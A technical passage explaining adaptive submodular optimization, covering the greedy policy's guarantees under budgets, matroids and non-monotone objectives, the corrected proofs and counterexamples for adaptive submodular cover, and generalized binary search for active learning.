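Keeping ε small takes many samples. If there are 100 tests, a budget of ten, and every gain lies between 0 and 1, the greedy policy needs almost 1,000 estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 61,000 samples per estimate make all of them accurate to within 0.01 with 99% probability. The gain of each chosen test may then fall short of the best by at most 0.02, or 0.2 over ten tests. The full procedure takes nearly 60 million simulated gains, and halving the error would take four times as many.

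### Skipping most of the computation

With adaptive submodularity, the greedy policy can also avoid computing most of the gains. A test's expected gain never rises, so any value computed earlier is still an upper bound on its current gain. Minoux used this fact in 1978 to speed up the greedy algorithm for sets, and Golovin and Krause extended his method, called lazy evaluation, to policies.

Suppose five tests have expected gains of 9, 7, 4, 3 and 2, and the policy carries out the first. The algorithm recomputes the gain of the second test and finds that it has fallen from 7 to 5. The other three gains were at most 4 and cannot have risen, so the second test is the best choice, and the algorithm has computed one gain instead of four. If the gain had fallen to 3.5, the algorithm would also have had to recompute the gain of the third test.

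The full algorithm keeps the tests in a priority queue, a data structure that quickly returns the entry with the highest number. Every test starts with the number +∞, which forces the algorithm to compute each gain once. After each observation, the algorithm takes the test at the top of the queue, recomputes its gain and puts it back with the new number. It repeats this until a recomputed gain is at least as large as every old number still in the queue. Apart from ties, it picks the same tests as the ordinary greedy policy, so the guarantee is unchanged.

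Without adaptive submodularity, this shortcut can miss the best test. For example, if sensors X and Y share a power supply, seeing X work might raise Y's expected gain from 3 rooms to 6, but the queue still lists it as 3. The algorithm may then pick a test with a gain of 4 without recomputing Y's gain.

Lazy evaluation may save little if every observation changes most of the gains. Shaojie Tang's 2020 paper *Beyond Pointwise Submodularity* gives a method that computes gains for only a random sample of the tests at each step. With n tests and a budget of k, it computes on the order of n log(1/ε) gains in total, however large k is, while the ordinary greedy policy computes about nk. Tang's method guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best value.

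### Bounding the best value for a particular problem

The 63% guarantee has to hold for the worst possible problem. For a given problem, one can often show that the greedy policy did better. Step 1 of the proof bounded what any k-test policy could still add by k times the largest expected gain. But a policy cannot collect the same test's gain k times, so a tighter bound is the sum of the k largest expected gains at that point:

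Δ(π*|ψ) ≤ the sum of the k largest values of Δ(e|ψ).

Here Δ(π*|ψ) is the expected gain from running π* after observing ψ. The bound holds whichever policy produced ψ, and running the greedy policy already computes most of the numbers in it. If tests have costs, we rank them by gain per unit cost and add up their gains in that order until the budget runs out, counting only the fraction of the last test's gain that the remaining budget covers.

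In the building, the two largest expected gains at the start are 3.5 and 3, so no policy with two sensors can cover more than 6.5 rooms on average. The greedy policy covers 5.75, which is at least 88% of the best possible value. An engineer can calculate this bound without knowing the best possible value, which is 6.25 rooms.

The bound can also be computed later in a run, by adding the k largest remaining gains to the current expected value. This is valid as long as no test outcome lowers the expected value, which is true of coverage. Each step of the greedy policy then gives a new bound, but the smallest one in a run may not be valid, because the later bounds depend on the outcomes. Only their averages over outcomes are certain to be at least as large as the best policy's average value, and picking the smallest in each run favours unlucky outcomes.

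The building example shows that the smallest bound in a run is not always valid. The first bound is always 6.5. If Z fails, the second bound is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, and the third is 3 if X also fails or 9 if X works. If Z works, neither later bound is below 6.5. The smallest bound is therefore 6.5 with probability 1/2, 6 with probability 1/4, and 3 with probability 1/4, for an average of 5.5 rooms. This is less than the 6.25 rooms that the best policy covers on average. Golovin and Krause instead averaged all the bounds in a run. One could also decide in advance which step's bound to use.

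### Temperature and traffic sensors

Golovin and Krause measured the benefit of both techniques on two sensor networks. The first had 46 temperature sensors at Intel Research Berkeley, with readings every 30 seconds for five days in 2004. The second had 357 sensors measuring traffic speeds on Interstate 880 in California, with data from 6 to 11 a.m. on every working day for a month.

They used the data to estimate how strongly readings at different locations vary together. They then simulated sensor selection with the entropy objective described earlier, varying the probability of failure.

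Evaluating the entropy formula took the most computing time. Lazy evaluation sped up the computation by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 7 for the temperature sensors and 30 to 38 for the traffic sensors. The speedup was larger when failures were more common. A failed sensor gives no new information about temperatures or speeds, so the remaining gains stay the same. The lazy algorithm can then take the next sensor from the queue without evaluating anything, while the plain version recomputes the gain of every remaining sensor.

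The bounds computed from the data were tighter than the general guarantee on both networks. Bounds based on the old gains stored in the queue were almost as tight as those based on freshly computed gains, but slightly more variable. These results measure the algorithm's speed and the value of its selections under the estimated model, but not how accurately the selected sensors predicted temperatures or speeds at the other locations.

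### Budgets of money and other limits

A strict money budget causes a problem that a limit on the number of tests does not. Suppose the budget is $100. One test costs $1 and adds 2 to the value, and another costs $100 and adds 100. The greedy policy buys the first because it has the larger gain per dollar, then can't afford the second, so it ends with a value of 2 instead of 100.

Golovin and Krause's theorem for tests with prices keeps the factor 1 − 1/e by relaxing the budget. If the remaining budget covers only a fraction of the next test's price, the policy runs the test with probability equal to that fraction. Here the greedy policy would run the second test with probability 99/100, so it would sometimes overspend but would pay $100 on average.

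*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes two remedies for when sets are chosen under a strict budget. Taking the better of the greedy set and the best single element within the budget guarantees ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the optimal value. Sviridenko showed in 2004 that running the greedy algorithm from every starting set of up to three elements that fits the budget, and keeping the best result, recovers the full 63%, though it takes much more computation.

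Other limits restrict which tests can be chosen together. A matroid is a rule for which sets are allowed. Any subset of an allowed set must also be allowed, and if one allowed set is larger than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. "At most k tests" and "at most one test from each group" are both matroids. To follow such a rule, the greedy policy only has to pick the test with the largest expected gain among those still allowed.

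*Adaptive Submodular Optimization under Matroid Constraints* (Golovin and Krause, 2011) proves that this policy obtains at least 1/(p + 1) of the best value when the tests must satisfy p matroid constraints. For a single matroid, the guarantee is one half. An α-approximate greedy policy obtains at least 1/(αp + 1).

The factor of one half is the best possible for the greedy policy. Suppose sensors A and B need the same socket, so the engineer can install only one of them, while C has its own socket. None of them ever fails. A and C each cover rooms 1 to 6, and B covers rooms 7 to 12, so all three have the same gain at the start. If the greedy policy picks A, it can no longer install B, and C adds nothing. It covers six rooms, while B and C together cover all twelve.

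The proof assigns each test that the best policy runs to a step of the greedy policy. For each realization, the tests can be assigned so that no step receives more than p of them and each test was still allowed at its step. The test that the greedy policy chose at that step had at least as large an expected gain as the assigned test, whose expected gain can only have fallen since. Running the best policy after the greedy one therefore adds at most p times the value that the greedy policy has already obtained. By monotonicity, the two together have at least as much value as the best policy alone, which gives the factor 1/(p + 1).

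The theorem also covers p-systems, a broader class of limits. An allowed selection from a pool of tests is maximal if no other test in the pool can be added to it. In a p-system, the largest maximal selection from any pool is at most p times the size of the smallest. Golovin and Krause's example is a dating service that recommends dates one at a time and receives feedback after each. Its limits form a 2-system, so the greedy policy obtains at least a third of the best value.

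When outcomes are independent, a more complicated method guarantees nearly 63% of the best adaptive policy's value for any single matroid. The algorithm of Asadpour and Nazerzadeh gives each test a probability of selection, starting at zero. It repeatedly simulates selections and outcomes using the current probabilities, estimates how much each test would add, finds the allowed set with the largest total, and slightly raises the probabilities of the tests in that set. Finally, it converts the probabilities into a single allowed set. The algorithm chooses this set before observing any real outcome, but its guarantee is still higher than the greedy policy's one half.

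### When a test can lower the value

Adaptive monotonicity fails if a test can lower the expected value of the objective, for example because the objective subtracts the inconvenience to the patient. Step 3 of the proof then no longer holds, because running the greedy policy first may reduce the value that the best policy would have obtained. Even for sets, the greedy algorithm has no constant-factor guarantee in this case, as *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) notes.

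For example, suppose 100 ordinary tests each add 1 to the value, but one special test fixes the value at 2 whatever other tests the policy runs. If a policy can run ten tests, the greedy policy starts with the special test, because it adds 2 rather than 1, and stays at 2. The best policy runs ten ordinary tests and reaches 10.

Choosing partly at random solves this problem. The adaptive random greedy policy lists the k tests with the largest expected gains and picks one uniformly at random. It pads the list with dummy tests that do nothing, so it never has to pick a test that is expected to lower the value. In the example, the special test can appear on the list of ten only in the first two steps, since its gain falls to 1 after one ordinary test and to 0 after two. The policy therefore avoids the special test with probability at least 0.9², or 81%, and reaches an average value of at least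 8.48.

In general, this policy obtains at least 1/e, about 37%, of the best value. *Non-Monotone Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (Gotovos, Karbasi and Krause, 2015) introduced the policy and proved this bound for objectives that are also submodular for every fixed realization. *Beyond Pointwise Submodularity* (Tang, 2020) proved the same bound without this requirement. Both proofs assume the objective is never negative, which may not be true if it subtracts the full price of every test.

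The loss is smaller if the objective is almost monotone. Suppose that adding elements to a set never reduces its value below a fraction m of what it was. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* shows that the greedy algorithm for sets then obtains at least m(1 − 1/e) of the best value, and the random version at least m(1 − 1/e) + (1 − m)/e. For m = 0.9, these bounds are 57% and 61%.

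With a strict budget of money, the factors are much lower. Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptive Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization Subject to a Knapsack Constraint*, gave the first constant guarantee, 1/9 of the best value, again assuming submodularity for every fixed realization. Tang's 2021 paper, also called *Beyond Pointwise Submodularity*, drops this assumption and guarantees 1/10, as well as 1/(2p + 4) for p-systems, which is 1/6 for a single matroid. The earlier result by Cui and colleagues, which needs the assumption, guarantees about 17% for a single matroid, so dropping the assumption lowers the guarantee only slightly.

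For a money budget, Tang's method randomly divides the tests into two groups. It then chooses at random between carrying out the single most valuable test, running the greedy policy on the first group, and running it on the second. The greedy policy ranks tests by gain per unit of cost. Dividing the tests limits the harm the greedy policy can do. Adaptive submodularity implies that the losses from adding tests from each group separately to the best policy total at most that policy's value, so the average loss is at most half of it.

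## Testing until a goal is reached

When the aim is to reach a goal value Q instead of using up a budget, the greedy policy still picks the test with the largest expected gain per unit of cost, but it stops only when it reaches Q. A guarantee is much harder to prove in this setting. The 63% bound for a fixed number of tests has stood since 2010, but Golovin and Krause published two bounds on the expected cost of reaching a goal, and both turned out to be wrong. The exact bound is still unknown.

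### The covering problem

The aim is to reach Q in every realization at the lowest expected cost. This is possible only if running all the tests always reaches Q, so we assume that f(E, φ) = Q for every φ. The bounds also depend on a gap η such that any value of f above Q − η equals Q. If f takes only whole-number values, η can be 1.

Suppose the engineer in the twelve-room building has to cover every room. Sensors X (rooms 1 to 6) and Y (rooms 7 to 12) cost $100 each and work with probability 1/2. A fail-safe system covers all twelve rooms for $450. At the start, X and Y each have an expected gain of 3 rooms per $100, compared with 2.67 for the fail-safe system. The greedy policy therefore installs X, and then Y whether or not X works. Unless both sensors work, it also has to buy the fail-safe system, so its expected cost is $200 + ¾ × $450 = $537.50. The best policy buys the fail-safe system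 immediately for $450, so the greedy policy costs 19% more. The possible values are 0, 6 and 12 rooms, so Q is 12 and η is 6.

A policy can stop only when its choices and their observed outcomes guarantee that it has reached the goal. Suppose sensors never fail and a building has three floors with four rooms each. A gas leak will start on one floor, and each floor is equally likely. The value is the number of covered rooms on the leaking floor, so Q is 4. Covering the first floor reaches the goal with probability 1/3, but installing sensors reveals nothing about where the leak will be, so the engineer has to cover all twelve rooms to be sure.

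Golovin and Krause therefore require a policy to continue until every realization that fits its observations has reached its full value. They call a problem self-certifying if, whenever a policy reaches the goal, its observations prove that it has. This holds whenever the value depends only on the completed tests and their outcomes, and the highest possible value is the same in every realization. The fail-safe example is self-certifying, but the gas leak example is not.

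For problems that are not self-certifying, the bounds include δ, the smallest probability of any realization. In the gas-leak example, Q/(δη) is 4/(1/3 × 1) = 12, the number of rooms the engineer really has to cover. Golovin and Krause use examples like this to show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln(Q/(δη)) for such problems.

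### The first bound and the gap in its proof

In 2010 and 2011, Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy policy's expected cost is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times that of the best policy in self-certifying problems, and at most 1 + ln(Q/(δη)) times in general. This was plausible because Wolsey had proved a similar logarithmic bound for sets. It would also have been almost impossible to improve, since Dinur and Steurer later showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln Q, even when every outcome is certain.

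Other researchers built on the claim. For example, *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) uses it repeatedly for tests with independent outcomes.

The proof bounds the greedy policy's cost per unit of value gained. Let OPT be the expected cost of the best policy. When the greedy policy has reached value x, the best policy could start from scratch and gain the remaining Q − x at an expected cost of OPT. By adaptive submodularity, some test must then cost at most OPT/(Q − x) per unit of value, and the greedy policy picks the test with the lowest cost per unit. Integrating this bound from x = 0 to x = Q − η gives OPT × ln(Q/η), and the last η units of value add at most OPT to the cost.

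The expected cost of the best policy changes with what the greedy policy has observed, so the proof has to average this cost over all the points where the greedy policy's runs pass a given value x, and show that the average is OPT. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, found that this step was wrong.

In their example, a patient has one of five equally likely diseases, and three yes-or-no tests are available. The greedy policy's first test separates diseases 1, 2 and 3 from diseases 4 and 5. If the first three remain, its second test separates disease 2 from diseases 1 and 3. The objective is 0.68 when three diseases remain, 0.88 when two remain and 1 when the policy has found the disease.

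Let x be 0.92, and consider the last point in each run where the value is still below x. In the runs for diseases 1 and 3, only those two diseases remain at that point. In the runs for diseases 4 and 5, only those two remain. In the run for disease 2, the value jumps from 0.68 to 1, so diseases 1, 2 and 3 all remain at that point. The original proof treated the groups {1, 3}, {4, 5} and {1, 2, 3} as if they did not overlap, so it counted diseases 1 and 3 twice.

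This example shows that the proof was faulty, but the claimed bound could still have been true. The greedy policy takes 2.4 tests on average to find the disease, and no policy with yes-or-no tests can separate five equally likely diseases in fewer.

### Two partial repairs

Golovin and Krause posted a revised version in 2017 with the weaker bound (1 + ln(Q/η))² for self-certifying problems. The bound requires two stronger conditions. Strong adaptive monotonicity requires that no possible test outcome lower the expected value, rather than only that no test lower it on average. Strong adaptive submodularity also requires that, given all the observations in ψ′, a test's expected gain be no larger when added to the tests in ψ′ than when added to the smaller set in ψ. Any adaptive submodular objective that is also submodular for every fixed realization satisfies this second condition.

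The new proof still adds up prices, but it replaces OPT with an adjusted cost that can be up to 1 + ln(Q/η) times as large. Adding up the prices contributes a second factor of 1 + ln(Q/η), so the new bound contains the square of that factor. For Q/η = 1,000, the guarantee worsens from a factor of 7.9 to 62.5. Golovin and Krause left open whether the original bound was true and whether it needed the stronger conditions.

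*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, by Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, restored a bound with a single logarithm without the stronger conditions. It proved that, with n tests of equal cost, the greedy policy's expected cost is at most (OPT + 1) ln(nQ/η) + 1. The paper describes this as a proof of Golovin and Krause's conjecture, but the bound depends on n, which the original bound did not. Adding useless tests therefore weakens the guarantee, even though it doesn't change what the greedy policy does. When costs are unequal, the bound also grows with the largest cost.

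### A factor of four

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed the bound's dependence on the number of tests and their prices. They proved that the greedy policy's expected cost is at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times that of the best policy. This factor is lower than the squared bound when Q/η is above about 20, and is 31.6 when Q/η = 1,000.

The theorem applies to an adaptive submodular objective if its value depends only on the completed tests and their outcomes, no outcome lowers that value, and running all the tests always reaches Q. Most applications meet these requirements. For example, a company that sees each cascade in full and wants at least Q people to adopt its product can use the greedy policy with a guarantee of 4(1 + ln Q). One exception is the objective that Golovin and Krause use to identify a hypothesis under an uneven prior.

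The proof measures time by the money spent so far. Let a(t) be the probability that the greedy policy is still running after spending t, and let o(t) be the same probability for the best policy. Each policy's expected cost is the area under its curve. In the fail-safe example, a(t) is 1 until the greedy policy has spent $200 and ¾ from then until $650, so the area is 200 + ¾ × 450 = $537.50, as before.

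Write f(ψ) for the value reached so far. While the greedy policy carries out test e, define its rate of progress as Δ(e|ψ) / (c(e)(Q − f(ψ))). This is the share of the remaining distance to the goal that e covers on average, per unit of cost. The greedy policy always picks the test with the highest rate, because Q − f(ψ) is the same for every test at that moment. Let L = 1 + ln(Q/η). The proof then goes as follows:

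1. The total progress in a single run is at most L. A test that covers a share s of the remaining distance lowers the logarithm of that distance by at least s. The distance starts at Q and is still at least η before the last test, so all the shares before the last test add up to at most ln(Q/η). The last test covers the whole remaining distance and adds 1. Runs that finish before time i make no progress after it, so the expected progress after time i is at most L·a(i).
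2. Suppose the greedy policy is still running at time t with observations ψ. Imagine starting the best policy from scratch with a budget of t/(2L). Whenever it finishes within this budget, it covers the whole remaining distance. By adaptive submodularity, each new test e that it runs gains at most Δ(e|ψ) on average, so it cannot progress faster than the greedy policy's current rate. That rate must therefore be at least 2L/t times the probability, given ψ, that the best policy finishes within the budget.
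3. Now average over all possible ψ. The probability that the greedy policy is still running at time t while the best policy would have finished by time t/(2L) is at least a(t) − o(t/(2L)). The greedy policy's expected rate at time t is therefore at least (2L/t)(a(t) − o(t/(2L))).
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give L·a(i) ≥ ∫ (2L/t)(a(t) − o(t/(2L))) dt, where the integral runs over all t after i. Divide by L and integrate over every i from 0 upwards. Each time t then counts once for every i between 0 and t, which cancels the 1/t. If C is the greedy policy's expected cost, the result is C ≥ 2C − 4L·OPT, so C ≤ 4L·OPT.

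Any number β above 1 could replace the 2 in the budget t/(2L). The factor would then be β²/(β − 1), which is smallest at β = 2.

For tests with independent outcomes, *Minimum Latency Submodular Cover* (2011) had earlier compared the probabilities of still running, but only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Al-Thani and colleagues report that this method gave a factor of 56 instead of 4. Part of their improvement comes from comparing the probabilities at every moment, and the rest comes from a tighter version of step 1.

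The greedy policy can do far better on real problems than these bounds guarantee. Al-Thani and colleagues used it to identify toxins by checking symptoms one at a time, using a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They filled in missing entries at random and removed toxins with identical symptoms. In one version with 405 toxins, the policy needed 8.74 checks on average, exactly the theoretical minimum for yes-or-no tests, although the bound for a problem of this size only guarantees a result within a factor of 28 of optimal. Even with only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, the policy stayed within 4% of the minimum.

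### Four tests for which greedy choice is not optimal

Al-Thani and colleagues asked whether the factor of 4 could be removed. In *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Harris and Nagarajan (2024) used a counterexample with four tests to show that it cannot be removed entirely.

Suppose a mechanic needs to locate one spare part. Four warehouses each have it with probability 0.2779, independently of each other, and are out of stock with probability p = 0.7221. The mechanic can make four enquiries:

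- Enquiry a costs 1 and reveals whether warehouse 1 or 2 has the part.
- Enquiry b costs 1 and reveals whether warehouse 3 or 4 has it.
- Enquiry c costs 1 and reveals whether warehouse 1 or 3 has it.
- Enquiry d goes to the manufacturer, who always has the part, and costs 1/(1 − p), or about 3.60.

The value is 1 after any positive answer and 0 until then, so Q and η are both 1. As long as every answer is negative, the expected gains per unit of cost are as follows:

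| Negative answers so far | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.278 |
| c | 0.278 | 0.278 | – | 0.278 |
| c and a | – | 0.278 | – | 0.278 |
| a | – | 0.479 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| a and b | – | – | 0 | 0.278 |

No entry increases as negative answers come in, and after a positive answer every gain is 0. The remaining cases follow by swapping a and b, so the objective is adaptive submodular. It is also self-certifying and satisfies the two stronger conditions of the 2017 theorem.

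Enquiries a, b and c are tied at the start, and we can assume the greedy policy picks c. It then continues with a, b and d until it gets a positive answer. It always pays for c. It pays for a if warehouses 1 and 3 are both out of stock, for b if warehouse 2 is too, and for d if all four are. Its expected cost is

1 + p² + p³ + p⁴/(1 − p) = 1 + 0.521 + 0.377 + 0.978 ≈ 2.88.

The best policy makes enquiries a, b and d in that order. It pays for b if warehouses 1 and 2 are out of stock, and for d if all four are, so its expected cost is

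1 + p² + p⁴/(1 − p) = 1 + 0.521 + 0.978 ≈ 2.50.

The greedy policy therefore costs 15% more than necessary. Ties are not essential to this result, since very slightly lowering the cost of c and raising that of d forces the greedy policy to choose this order.

The whole loss comes from choosing c first. A negative answer to c rules out one of a's warehouses and one of b's, which makes both enquiries less useful, whereas a negative answer to a leaves b as useful as before. But the greedy policy ranks enquiries only by their chance of immediate success, which is the same for all three. It can't recover the loss after c fails, because going straight to the manufacturer costs 3.60, and trying a or b first, or both, has the same expected cost.

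Here Q = 1, so the bounds 1 + ln Q and (1 + ln Q)² both equal 1. If either bound held for tests with prices, the greedy policy would be optimal in this example. It is not, so both bounds are false for such tests. Harris and Nagarajan then searched by computer through larger problems of the same kind, with more hidden variables and overlapping tests, and found one in which the greedy policy costs at least 1.3 times as much as the best policy.

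### What remains of the earlier bounds

This example shows one error in the 2017 proof. For self-certifying problems, the proof assumes that a test's expected gain is at least η unless it is zero. Even if this is true of realized gains, it need not be true of expected gains. Enquiry a has an expected gain of 0.479, while η is 1. The version of the squared bound for general problems uses δη in place of η, and the four enquiries do not contradict it. Its factor is about 18 here because the least likely combination of answers has probability 0.04.

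The counterexample also depends on unequal prices. If all four enquiries cost the same, the greedy policy would start with d, which always succeeds. More generally, no counterexample with equal prices can have Q = η. If we keep running tests that could still fail, and each one does, we must run out of such tests before we run out of tests altogether, because running all the tests always reaches the goal. Any remaining test is then certain to succeed. By adaptive submodularity, its expected gain was at least as large at the start, so it was certain to succeed then too. With equal prices, the greedy policy picks such a test first and finishes after one test, which is optimal.

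The original proof of the squared bound for equal prices therefore fails, though the bound itself has not been refuted. Golovin and Krause derived it from the theorem with prices, and the faulty assumption about expected gains is still false when prices are equal. The theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues implies the squared bound when Q/η is above about 20 and their requirements hold. For smaller ratios, the bound remains unproved except when Q = η.

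With arbitrary prices, the smallest constant C for which C(1 + ln(Q/η)) is always a valid guarantee lies between 1.3 and 4. No later work seems to have narrowed this range. The lower limit comes from a problem with Q = 1, so it does not exclude a bound such as 2 + ln(Q/η), which would be much better than the current one for large Q. The limit also applies only to the greedy policy, so another efficient method might achieve 1 + ln(Q/η).

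### Independent outcomes

If the outcomes of different tests are independent, the bound that Golovin and Krause first claimed is correct. An older bound for this case guarantees an approximation factor of k(1 + ln R) for objectives with whole-number values, where k is the number of possible outcomes of each test and R is the largest value that a single test can have. After the error was found, Hellerstein and Kletenik filled in missing details of the older bound's proof and extended it to fractional values in *Revisiting the Approximation Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*.

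In *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021), Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy removed the factor of k and proved the bound 1 + ln(Q/η), where η is now the smallest nonzero gain from any test. For whole-number values, they proved a slightly better bound, H(Q) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Q. With Q = 12, this is 3.10, compared with 3.48 for 1 + ln 12. Because set cover is a special case, the limit of about ln Q for efficient algorithms still applies, so the bound is almost as good as possible. The result also restores the bound that the 2013 work on Boolean functions relied on.

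In the fail-safe example, where the sensors fail independently and Q/η is 2, the greedy policy's cost is guaranteed to be at most 1.69 times the optimum. Its actual cost was 1.19 times the optimum.

A search for a single success shows why independence matters. Suppose test i succeeds with probability q_i and costs c_i, and a policy runs tests i and j in turn, stopping if the first succeeds. Starting with i has an expected cost of c_i + (1 − q_i)c_j, and starting with j has an expected cost of c_j + (1 − q_j)c_i. Starting with i therefore has the lower expected cost exactly when q_i/c_i is larger than q_j/c_j. If the outcomes are independent, these probabilities stay the same after every failure, so swapping neighbouring tests into decreasing order of q/c never raises the expected cost. The greedy policy runs the tests in this order, so it is optimal, as the bound implies when Q = η.

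This argument fails for the warehouse enquiries because they share warehouses. If c fails, a and b are less likely to succeed, so the order of the first two enquiries also affects the cost of the later ones.

### Worst cases, large bills and time

A plan with a low average cost can still carry a small risk of a very large bill. Suppose one plan costs $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $1,000 in the remaining case, while another always costs $10. The first plan costs about $2 on average. Someone who cannot afford a large bill might prefer to minimize the average squared cost, which is about 1,001 for the first plan and 100 for the second. Al-Thani and colleagues proved that the greedy policy's average squared cost is at most 27(1 + ln(Q/η))² times the lowest possible. More generally, if the cost is raised to any power r ≥ 1 before averaging, the factor is (r + 1)^(r+1) × (1 + ln(Q/η))^r. The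 same greedy policy satisfies the bound for every r, so the planner does not have to choose r in advance.

Golovin and Krause proved that the greedy policy's worst-case cost is at most 1 + ln(Q/(δη)) times the lowest possible worst-case cost. This bound needs only ordinary adaptive monotonicity and adaptive submodularity, and neither correction affected it.

Its proof uses the theorem for fixed budgets. Let k be the lowest possible worst-case cost. Once the greedy policy reaches a cost of k ln(Q/(δη)), its average value is above Q − δη. If it had not yet covered some realization, the average would be at least δη below Q, because that realization has a probability of at least δ and its value is at least η below Q. The greedy policy must therefore have covered every realization, though it may still have to finish a test already under way. That test costs at most k, which accounts for the 1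 in the bound.

A single very unlikely realization can weaken this guarantee considerably. A realization with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the factor. Golovin and Krause therefore suggest that a planner without strong prior beliefs use a distribution as close to uniform as possible, provided the objective remains adaptive submodular.

Golovin and Krause proved that, again under the ordinary conditions, the greedy policy's total value forgone over time is at most four times the lowest possible. This factor does not depend on Q, η or δ. Feige, Lovász and Tetali showed in 2004 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, even when every outcome is known in advance.

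## Finding the right hypothesis when labels are exact

Active learning with exact labels is a covering problem in which the elements to cover are the wrong hypotheses. Each label eliminates every hypothesis that predicted a different label. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, because the labels are always correct, so the learner can stop when only one hypothesis remains.

Let H be a set of m hypotheses with prior probabilities p(h). A test requests the label of one example, and every hypothesis predicts a label for every example, so each hypothesis is one realization. Assume that every two hypotheses disagree on at least one example, since labels could not otherwise distinguish them. Golovin and Krause define the objective as the prior probability of the hypotheses eliminated so far, f = 1 − p(V), where V is the version space.

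### What a label is expected to eliminate

Suppose a voice message is either business or personal. Among the surviving hypotheses, let a be the total prior probability of those that predict "business" and b the total for those that predict "personal". The label is "business" with probability a/(a + b), in which case it eliminates b. Otherwise it eliminates a. The expected gain is therefore

Δ = a/(a + b) × b + b/(a + b) × a = 2ab/(a + b).

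This is the harmonic mean of a and b. It grows with a, because its slope in a is 2b²/(a + b)², and by symmetry it also grows with b. Further labels can only eliminate hypotheses, so a and b cannot increase, and neither can the expected gain. The objective is therefore adaptive submodular. It is also adaptive monotone, since no label can reduce the probability already eliminated. The argument works for any prior.

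The argument also works for more than two labels. Let a_o be the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict label o, and let s be the sum of all the a_o. The expected gain is then s − (Σ a_o²)/s. Its slope in any one a_o is (s − a_o)² plus the squares of the other labels' probabilities, all divided by s², so the slope is never negative.

### Eight thresholds on a line

For example, seven voice messages numbered from shortest to longest have eight possible cut-offs between personal and business calls, all equally likely. Message 1 is a business call under only one of the eight cut-offs, so a = 1/8, b = 7/8 and the expected gain is 0.219. Message 4 is a business call under four of them, so its expected gain is 0.5.

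| Expected gain of message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.219 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| After message 4 turns out to be business | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.188 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If message 4 is a business call, all the longer messages are too, so labelling them gains nothing. Four cut-offs remain, and message 1 now separates one of them from the other three, for an expected gain of 0.188. If message 4 is personal, the gains in the second row appear in reverse order, and message 1 has a gain of 0. Every gain has fallen in both cases.

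The greedy policy starts with message 4, continues with message 2 or 6, and then needs one more label. The three labels eliminate prior probability of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, leaving only the true cut-off, which has the remaining 0.125. No policy can do better, because two yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most four cut-offs.

Adaptive submodularity depends here on measuring elimination by prior probability. If the objective instead measured the fraction of the probability remaining in the version space, the expected gain from labelling message 1 would rise from 22% to 37.5% when message 4 turns out to be business, which would violate the condition. The greedy policy would still pick the same messages, because rescaling multiplies all the gains at a given moment by the same number.

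The 63% guarantee for a fixed number of labels applies here but is of little use, because no policy can eliminate more than a total probability of 1, and two even splits already eliminate 0.75. Eliminating the last few wrong hypotheses is the hard part, so the bounds on the number of labels needed to reach a goal are more useful.

### Generalized binary search

At any moment, s = a + b is the same for every message, and the expected gain equals (s² − (a − b)²)/(2s), which is largest when a and b are as close as possible. The greedy policy therefore requests the label that splits the remaining probability most evenly, as in generalized binary search. When the hypotheses are equally probable thresholds on a line, this is ordinary binary search. If labels have different prices, the greedy policy divides each label's expected gain by its price.

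When tests can have more than two outcomes, splitting the hypotheses "most evenly" can mean several things. Suppose ten equally likely hypotheses remain. One test splits them into groups of 5 and 5, and another into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) studies a greedy rule that makes the largest group as small as possible, so it picks the first test. The rule based on expected gain picks the second, which leaves four hypotheses on average instead of five. For yes-or-no tests with equal prices, the two rules always agree.

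### Bounds on the expected number of labels

Researchers analysed generalized binary search long before adaptive submodularity was introduced. Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom proved in 1999 that, for yes-or-no tests with equal prices, its expected number of tests is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible. Dasgupta rediscovered the rule for active learning in 2004 and proved that the factor is at most 4 ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. Adler and Heeringa proved in 2012 that the factor is at most 1 + ln m for m equally likely hypotheses, even when tests have different prices.

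Adaptive submodularity gives a second way to derive an approximation factor. If all m hypotheses are equally likely, the goal value Q is 1 − 1/m, because every hypothesis except the true one must be eliminated. The smallest gap η is 1/m, the probability of a single remaining false hypothesis, so Q/η = m − 1. Golovin and Krause's corrected theorem of 2017 gives a factor of (1 + ln(m − 1))², and the later theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues gives 4(1 + ln(m − 1)). For 1,024 hypotheses, these factors are 62.9 and 31.7.

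Adler and Heeringa's factor is only 7.9 in that case, almost exactly what Golovin and Krause first claimed. The original claim was therefore essentially right for yes-or-no tests and equally likely hypotheses, even though its proof was wrong. The second route's advantage is that it allows any number of outcomes.

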